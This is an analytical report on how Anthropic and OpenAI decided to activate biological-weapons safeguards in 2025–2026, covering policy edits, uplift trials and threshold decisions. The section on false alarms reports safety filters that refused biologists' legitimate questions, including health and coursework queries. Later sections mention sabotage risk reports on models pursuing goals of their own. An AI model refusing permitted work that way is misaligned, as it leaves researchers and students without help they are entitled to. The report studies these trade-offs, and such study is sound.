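The other disputed edit concerned a promise Anthropic made in the first version of its policy, in 2023, "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The aim was for the company always to know what the next danger level looked like before reaching it.

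Freelance journalist Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully keeping this promise. He wrote that the original commitment covered both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision. After he published the article, the company added that its current policy did define the ASL-4 thresholds.

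Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines CBRN-4, the level at which a model could substantially help a state weapons programme. But it does not include the warning tests, and it leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for biology to a future update.

Anthropic had dropped the commitment in version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, 52 days before it activated ASL-3. It disclosed this in the changelog, explaining that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into groups and that it would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its web page about the policy's history, Anthropic mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Lovely's "quietly" is therefore a fair description of the web page but a somewhat unfair one of the policy document.

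Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible. A model might be close to the next threshold in biology and far from it in AI research, so a single definition of ASL-4 would not mean much. But the change made it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's decision to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, which relied partly on a set of creative biology questions that had no passing score. If Anthropic had published in advance the results it would treat as a warning, outsiders could have compared Opus 4's scores with them.

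Under Anthropic's policy, a model that the company cannot clear counts as having crossed the threshold, so the company should then prepare for the next level. If Anthropic had also argued that it had not "reached" ASL-3 because it applied the safeguards only as a precaution, that defence would have been weak.

Lovely accepts that a company should be able to revise its policy as it learns, but wants it to distinguish clearly between clarifying a commitment and abandoning one. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the suggestion that the company could change the policy at any time. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real check, but it is part of the company's own governance and did not prevent either edit.

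### From warning to activation

Anthropic had issued its warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. That model did somewhat better than its predecessors on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. Anthropic says it decided to protect its next leading model whatever the tests showed because it wanted the safeguards in place before they were required, and because it expected their first version to need a good deal of correction in use.

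OpenAI had described its models as close to the High capability threshold in biology since February, but did not publish a post dedicated to the subject until 18 June. In it, the company said it was adding safeguards and working with outside experts, and announced a biodefence summit for July. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes the company as rejecting a "wait and see" policy of deciding how strong its safeguards should be only after a biological attack.

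Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" in these safeguards, and that when automated detection missed harmful uses, human reviewers had to catch them before anyone came to harm. A month later, OpenAI's main biological monitor missed about 16 per cent of the dangerous items in a deliberately difficult test, so reaching near perfection depended heavily on the reviewers.

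The table shows the number of days from each public step to the day the safeguards were activated, which was 22 May for Claude Opus 4 and 17 July for ChatGPT agent.

| Developer | Public step | Date | Days to activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First policy defines ASL-3 | 19 September 2023 | 611 |
| Anthropic | Plans for ASL-3 safeguards | 15 October 2024 | 219 |
| Anthropic | Warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 87 |
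| Anthropic | Narrower definition of insider risk | 14 May 2025 | 8 |
| OpenAI | Models described as "on the cusp" of High | 25 February 2025 | 142 |
| OpenAI | o3 released, with the same warning | 16 April 2025 | 92 |
| OpenAI | Post on preparing for High capability | 18 June 2025 | 29 |

Anthropic began preparing before the Sonnet 3.7 warning, so the 87 days after it understate the preparation time. In its plans of October 2024, Anthropic had already listed controls to let staff computers run only approved software, a requirement that several people authorise access to the weights, and decoy files that would reveal an intruder. It noted at the time that many of the security measures were already in place and that its teams were building the filters. Of the main security controls it highlighted in May 2025, only the limits on outgoing data were missing from the October list, and these were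 also the least finished.

The work had therefore been going on for at least seven months, and probably much longer, when the warning came. The work now had a deadline, because Anthropic knew it would release its next leading model with the safeguards.

OpenAI's case is similar, though its documents show less of the work. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after its June post, but building the safeguards took longer, since OpenAI wrote in the post that it was already adding them. The company was already investing in them in February, 142 days before the release, and the UK AI Security Institute began its tests on o3 with an earlier set of protections. The safeguards therefore took at least 142 days to prepare. OpenAI did not say when its security work began.

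Google disclosed even less about how long its preparation took. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that set off the cyber alert came out on 25 March 2025, and Google had mitigations in place by August, so the interval was at most a little over four months. In biology, Google announced the alert for Deep Think and the safeguards on the same day.

Companies appear to have begun preparing before the public warnings of 2025. This matters when estimating how early a warning must come. If Anthropic had begun only after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it would have had 87 days for work that took at least 219.

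### If the safeguards had not been ready

If safeguards are late, Anthropic's policy allows interim measures for both security and deployment. For security, Anthropic gives the example of moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. This could work for a model in storage, but it would be hard to combine with a public release. If no interim measure gave enough protection, the company would have to delete the weights.

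Anthropic would also have to pause the training of any model at least as capable, as measured by effective compute, until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. It could then resume training even if the filters were not finished, though unfinished filters could still delay a product. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had described the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the most notable part of the original policy.

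OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore have held ChatGPT agent back and continued to train its successors while it finished the safeguards. That would have been less disruptive than a pause, but the weights of a possibly dangerous model would have stayed on servers that did not yet meet the company's own standard, where they could have been stolen even though the model was unreleased.

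Deleting a leading model or pausing training would be extremely expensive, so a company that falls slightly short of a requirement would find it cheaper to change the requirement. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the insider footnote for this reason, but the edit shows how easily a company could do so, since it took only one footnote and a board vote. The pressure to change a requirement is greatest when a valuable model is finished before the security work.

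Anthropic anticipated this problem 18 months before it needed the ASL-3 safeguards. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it argued that missed safety deadlines should directly affect a company's ability to train and release models. It also reported that its security team and several other teams had needed to hire heavily to have "a reasonable chance" of being ready for ASL-3 in time.

The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which could settle part of the dispute over the insider footnote. Because the review covers procedure rather than substance, it could establish the day Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but probably not whether the controls in place that day would have satisfied the earlier wording.

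## Whether the tests measured the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI put these safeguards in place based on tests that used question sets, written plans and specialists' judgement but involved no laboratory work. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate procedures by hand and persist through months of failure.

How much a test score reveals about harm depends on which of these stages stops most attackers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of drawing up a sound plan, 20 per cent of obtaining the materials, 5 per cent of succeeding in the laboratory and 20 per cent of releasing the result effectively. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance is

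0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

A model that gave every novice a perfect plan would only double the overall chance of success, while one that raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 5 to 20 per cent would quadruple it. A test of planning is therefore a poor guide to the overall danger if planning is not the main obstacle. A plan's score is also different from its chance of success. The plans written with Claude Opus 4 earned 63 per cent of the marks on average, but every one contained a critical failure.

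### Epoch AI's review of the tests

Three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found ten tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they ran such tests. Trials with human participants were especially rare. In a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

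Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's virology test the most informative of the common ones, because its authors wrote it to capture practical know-how relevant to growing animal viruses. They thought less of the protocol questions from LAB-Bench, which OpenAI had adapted. Each question alters a published protocol, and an attacker could look up the correct version. A third common benchmark resembled a science quiz.

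Ho and Berg also disputed Anthropic's description of the virology test as saturated. The best model at the time scored 43.8 per cent, so the test could still separate stronger models from weaker ones. On most other public benchmarks, models were close to the maximum. A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they found a high score "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks nearly always leave out complications of the real task.

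The remaining tests were harder to judge because the developers disclosed so little about them. Ho and Berg could not tell where the limits in Anthropic's planning trial came from, and they too questioned whether a 5× result was possible. In a footnote they suggest a formula for the undefined "raw uplift":

raw uplift = (model group's score − control group's score) ÷ model group's score.

This fits Anthropic's figures better than a simple difference does. An uplift of 5× gives a raw uplift of exactly 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, so the two limits would be equivalent. Opus 4's raw uplift would be 0.60.

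Ho and Berg then considered two objections that the most sceptical experts raise about AI and biological weapons. The first is that the work requires somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire only by doing it and that written tests cannot measure. The second is that a virology laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg accepted that the developers' tests hardly addressed either obstacle, but doubted that the obstacles were as large as the sceptics claimed. Virologists did not seem to rank physical skill above the other difficulties, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

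Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 protections. These conclusions are consistent under Anthropic's rule, which requires the company to show that a model is safe, but the same reasoning applies well beyond Opus 4. They point out that nobody knew how o4-mini, which they considered roughly as capable, would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

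### Anthropic's later explanation

Anthropic answered some of these doubts in September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* The company described the danger as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large it was. It again conceded that written trials are imperfect proxies for a real attack, but argued that they still showed a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also reported that participants using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors in their plans than the control group.

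Anthropic also disclosed a 2024 laboratory study in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well. That left no room for Claude to help, so the study could not measure uplift. Anthropic concluded that inexperience in the laboratory may be less of an obstacle than many people assume. If that is right, sceptics lose one of their main reasons not to worry. But eight people doing simple procedures is weak evidence, and Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

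### 153 novices in a laboratory

The larger study appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Google DeepMind had already used preliminary results from the trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

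The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The models included Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August. The trial therefore tested several of the models at issue in the 2025 decisions, with roughly the people the thresholds describe as users.

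Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

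In the table, the P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

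On the main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse, but too few people finished for the difference to be meaningful. That group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

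Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It estimated an uplift of 1.42× on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86 per cent probability that the AI models helped at all.

### Why the models helped so little

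One possible explanation is that participants lacked hands-on skills. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

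The distinction matters because later models can correct bad advice more easily than they can supply manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, a task done on a computer. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

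The higher figure may overstate novices' ability, since people who solved the computer problem were perhaps also better at lab work. Still, it suggests that a good part of the failure came from the models' answers rather than people's lab skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Models of the same generation had a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice work, and 47 others did the programming tasks, so the range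 of participants was narrow. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to get the most out of them.

| What people did | Uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an attack plan with Opus 4 | 2.53× | Not published |
| Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16× | 2.63–6.87 |
| Completed a typical laboratory task | 1.42× | 0.74–2.62 |
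| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 0.79× | 0.24–2.62 |

The studies used different people, tasks and scoring, so their ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, uplift was largest on problems people could solve entirely at a screen and smaller when they had to work with cells, as a sceptic would have predicted.

### Whether the trial vindicates or refutes the 2025 decisions

The trial was too small to prove the alarm false, even though 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 40.4 per cent of the group with models and 18.8 per cent of the internet group would finish. Because only five people in the internet group finished, at least 13 of the 77 people with models, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, would have had to finish for the difference to be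 statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

The conditions also differed from a real attempt, with some differences making success easier and others making it harder. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which removed obstacles that an attacker would face. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home, and had little at stake. Forty per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to explain the problem.

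Under its rule, Anthropic had to decide whether it could show that Opus 4 was sufficiently below the threshold. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42× is lower than the 1.70× at which Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, but the top of the estimate's range, 2.62×, is higher than the 2.53× at which Anthropic declined to clear Opus 4. The comparison is loose because the trial tested laboratory tasks, while the 1.70× and 2.53× figures concern written plans. Even so, an executive who had seen the trial in May 2025 could have argued for or against clearing Opus 4. OpenAI's committee would have had the same difficulty deciding whether the help was "meaningful".

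No executive could have seen the trial's result before these releases. Luca Righetti, another senior author, writes for METR (2026) that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He proposes running such trials about twice a year as a check on the quicker tests, but only for releases that a company can partly reverse. That excludes models with published weights, such as gpt-oss.

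The result led some people to lower their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. They were all also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

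That is a real reduction, but the risk is still not negligible. It also applies to the models of mid-2025, and no team appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated in 2026, 7 per cent of the model group would complete the core sequence. That forecast may be too low, since the newest models score between 55 and 61 per cent on the virology test that o3 had led with 43.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times.

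### False alarms and missed alarms

A developer that acts on uncertain evidence can make two mistakes. It can apply costly safeguards to a harmless model, or release a dangerous one without them. A wider warning margin makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their full cost, including the legitimate work they block, then acting is worthwhile when

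p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

The forecasts give a rough idea of how large L is. Parry and colleagues asked respondents what they would forecast if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without. The median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion in expected damage. Suppose one developer's safeguards prevented a tenth of that, or $400 million, and cost $40 million a year. They would be worth having if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 10 per cent. The tenth and the $40 million are invented. The forecasts also varied widely, and in the first survey the upper-quartile estimate of the outbreak risk was 200 times the lower-quartile one. People who disagree that much about L will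 disagree about almost any margin, even if they interpret the test results the same way.

Sceptics tend to think L is small. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, says the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it". Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. The companies have made a similar argument. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after biosecurity experts told the New York Times about alarming answers from several chatbots, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such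 answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. That reply is hard to reconcile with their reasons for the safeguards, although they also acknowledged continuing risks.

If the alarm was false, biologists had questions blocked needlessly, and the companies wasted computing power, staff time and security work. The loss to research is hard to measure because nobody records which experiments a refused answer would have improved. Some scientists quoted by SFist fear that tighter limits could slow drug discovery. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist goes much further, accusing the company of fear-mongering that could bring on heavy regulation and hold back new therapies. The biologist's main example is Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model whose filters reportedly blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.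 That example concerns the breadth of a later filter, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was wrong to act in May 2025.

Other critics thought the companies had been slow. A month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had outscored virologists on SecureBio's test in the virologists' own specialities. The researchers had sent their results to the main developers months earlier. OpenAI told TIME that it had added new protections against biological risks to its newly released models, and xAI promised safeguards for future versions of Grok. Anthropic had published its models' scores but, according to TIME, proposed no specific measures in response. These critics held that the warning came when models first beat the experts, and that the public then used such models for months without the full safeguards.

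Many people are reassured by novices' lack of laboratory experience, but Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since 55 per cent of the novices without a model managed the cell culture task, far more than the trial's designers expected. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence, which gives some support to their opponents.

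If the companies did act late, any resulting harm is not yet visible. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place. This is weak evidence that any delay was safe, because such attacks would be very rare even if models had made them several times more likely. RAND (2026) argues that some defences take years to build, so waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a period without protection.

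Righetti, whose own trial lowered the estimates of risk, also thinks companies should start building safeguards well before any trial finds a dangerous uplift. He treats that deadline as separate from the date by which the safeguards must work reliably. Early use also gives a company time to reduce the number of harmless questions its filters block, so safeguards adopted on a false alarm can still lead to better filters later. That benefit depends on the company narrowing the filters as it learns, which the biologists who complained in 2026 did not believe was happening.

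## What became of the provisional measures

Anthropic and OpenAI presented their 2025 safeguards as provisional. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model's CBRN capabilities and said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. As of early October 2026, more than 16 months later, Anthropic appears not to have lifted the protections or published a study that settles whether Opus 4 needed them.

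### The question Anthropic left open

Anthropic had promised to do more testing but not to publish it, so the missing study does not break a commitment. The company did publish a long follow-up on Opus 4, the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), but it examines a different danger, the risk of sabotage by the model itself. Both METR and an internal team reviewed that report, so Anthropic was evidently able to study a released model in detail, with outside help, when it chose to.

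Anthropic first had occasion to return to the biological question in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the new model, like Opus 4, had the ASL-3 protections "as a precautionary measure". The upgrade met neither of the policy's conditions for a full assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but no planning trial, expert red-teaming or new tests with government partners. It concentrated on ruling out ASL-4.

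It also repeated a few of the tests for ASL-3. The table gives the scores Anthropic reported in August for both models.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 (rule-in above 0.80) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 (rule-in above 0.80) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Creative biology (a test for ASL-4) | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |

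Both models scored above the rule-in score on the first virology task and below it on the second, as Opus 4 had in May. The differences between the models are too small to mean much. In creative biology, Anthropic's figure for Opus 4 had risen from 0.45 in May to 0.47, a larger change than the gap between the two models. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial, which had come closest to deciding the matter.

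Anthropic had little to gain from establishing whether Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold. The filters would have stayed if the danger was confirmed, and ruling it out would only have let Anthropic remove them from a model it would soon replace. Good evidence was also slow to arrive. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the results of laboratory work were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

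Anthropic had declined to clear a model at an uplift of 2.53×, below a limit of 2.8×. A careful later study of the same model could have shown whether acting at that margin was too strict, about right or too late.

### How a precaution became permanent

Anthropic's explanation for the protections changed over the following year, without any announcement that a model had been shown to need them.

| Model | Date | Status |
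|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, because Anthropic could not rule out the need |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3, "as a precautionary measure" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3, "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | February and April 2026 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
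| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |

Anthropic had not found that Opus 4.5 passed the threshold, though its wording suggests that it had. It dropped the word "precautionary" and pointed to what the model could do, but the conclusions about CBRN weapons in the same system card concern only the next threshold up. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. In biology, its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

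The protections stayed on throughout, although Anthropic had reserved the right in May 2025 to remove them. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 had the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.6. In the latest version of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic may change the details of the protections but undertakes to "maintain or improve on" them, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones.

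CB-1 is the 2026 name for roughly the old CBRN-3 threshold. The new definition leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires the weapons it covers to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the related Mythos 5 treats the models as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic did the same for Opus 5 and, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), for Opus 5.5.

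This implies very little about Opus 4, because the models are a year newer and much more capable, the definition has changed, and "treat as" is again precautionary wording. The later cards do support the forecast behind the 2025 decision. Anthropic had expected its models to approach or cross the threshold soon, and within about a year it was treating its leading models as having crossed it.

One of the 2026 cards, however, offers some evidence that Opus 4 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons. In June, Anthropic judged this to be true of Claude Sonnet 5, with some uncertainty. Sonnet 5 was the most capable Sonnet model so far, and its predecessor Sonnet 4.5 had already been close to Opus 4.1 in biology, so if the judgment is right, it probably holds for Opus 4 too. The comparison is indirect, since Anthropic did not test Opus 4 and Sonnet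 5 side by side for this purpose, and the judgment does not rule out some help.

### OpenAI: one precaution confirmed, one still open

OpenAI's High classification in biology has also remained a precaution. The company continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High, and in May 2026 it still used the phrase "treated as" when it extended the status to GPT-5.5 Instant. It does not appear to have announced that any model meets the definition of High in biology. It had less need to after August 2025, when it began to justify the status as preparation for future models.

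OpenAI then took the same approach in cybersecurity. Its framework rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the coding model, launched on 5 February, was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution.

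Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in 25 days, but its doubt about biology has lasted almost 15 months. One likely reason is that a developer can test hacking more directly, and can learn within hours whether an exploit works on a test system. Testing whether a novice could produce a virus takes people, a laboratory and months of work, and Active Site's trial with 153 novices still didn't settle the question.

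OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at Critical, so the company could finish its 2025 models before settling their status. But doubt about Astra led OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, before it had concluded that the model was Critical.

### The next threshold up

A developer that applies safeguards early usually still has to show that its model is below the next threshold. Under the policy it had in 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model with ASL-3 protections did not need ASL-4. The release then depended on the tests for ASL-4, and the tests for ASL-3 mattered much less.

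Those tests become less useful in the same way, because each new model tends to do better on them. If the rule-out score is 50, the rule-in score is 80, and each new model gains 10 points, about three models in a row will score between the two, where the test is inconclusive. A harder test eventually has the same problem. It also has to be ready before models reach that range on the old test, and it takes longer to build because the skill it measures is rarer.

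In May 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, largely because it performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7 on work relevant to experts. In August it reached the same decision about Opus 4.1, largely because that model performed much like Opus 4. All the models still scored below the rule-out score on four of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 was "substantially below concerning thresholds".

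By November, Anthropic could no longer rely on a new model's resemblance to earlier ones. It found that Opus 4.5 did about as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better, on most biology tests. But in an uplift trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models. Participants using it scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, although their remaining errors would have made their protocols fail. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would like.

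Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic did not know exactly what to test for. It described CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one. Information about such programmes is restricted, so the company had limited knowledge of who the attackers would be, which abilities they lacked and how a test score would translate into real risk. With Opus 4, it had at least been able to set a limit of 2.8× in advance.

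In May, Anthropic did not consider critical errors in the plans that people wrote with Opus 4 enough to clear the model for CBRN-3. In November, critical errors were one of its main reasons for clearing Opus 4.5 for CBRN-4. Both decisions can be right, because the two thresholds concern different attackers and CBRN-4 is much more demanding. But the ASL-3 safeguards were ready to use in May. In November, failing to clear Opus 4.5 would have required ASL-4 safeguards for biology, which Anthropic had not yet specified.

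### A way round the second proof

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covers models that can automate an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.5 had just about reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could simply rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. Anthropic expected it to struggle with collaboration and with weeks of self-directed work, which the short benchmark tasks did not measure.

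The survey is useful evidence because the respondents had seen the model succeed and fail at real work. But it is a weak basis for a safety decision, because all 18 worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model and had not set in advance how many dissenting answers would have changed the outcome. Anthropic itself thought that a model with very good supporting software might not be far from the threshold.

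At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to cause unacceptable harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic then promised to write this argument, which it called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. By again meeting the requirements as a precaution, it would comply with the policy without "making difficult calls about edge cases" or having to prove that a model was below the threshold, which had become too hard.

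Anthropic published the first report under this promise on 10 February 2026, for Opus 4.6. Its announcement repeated that ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

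The solution worked for AI research because the next level required a report, which takes skilled people's time but does not block customers or call for a new kind of data centre. Anthropic could not do the same for CBRN-4, where the next step might have meant stopping well-funded state attackers from stealing the model weights. Precautionary activation is therefore easiest where the next set of safeguards already exists or takes few resources to add, which is not necessarily where the danger is greatest.

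### Anthropic's version 3.0

Two weeks after that report, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons: the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at higher levels that a company could hardly meet alone. On the last point, it cited RAND, which had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

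It also described a drawback of acting on uncertain evidence. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, it could use its findings to persuade governments and other companies to act. It never had a definite finding, so it had only a "weak external case". A company can add safeguards to its own model because it is unsure whether the model is dangerous, but that uncertainty does little to persuade a competitor to spend money on safeguards.

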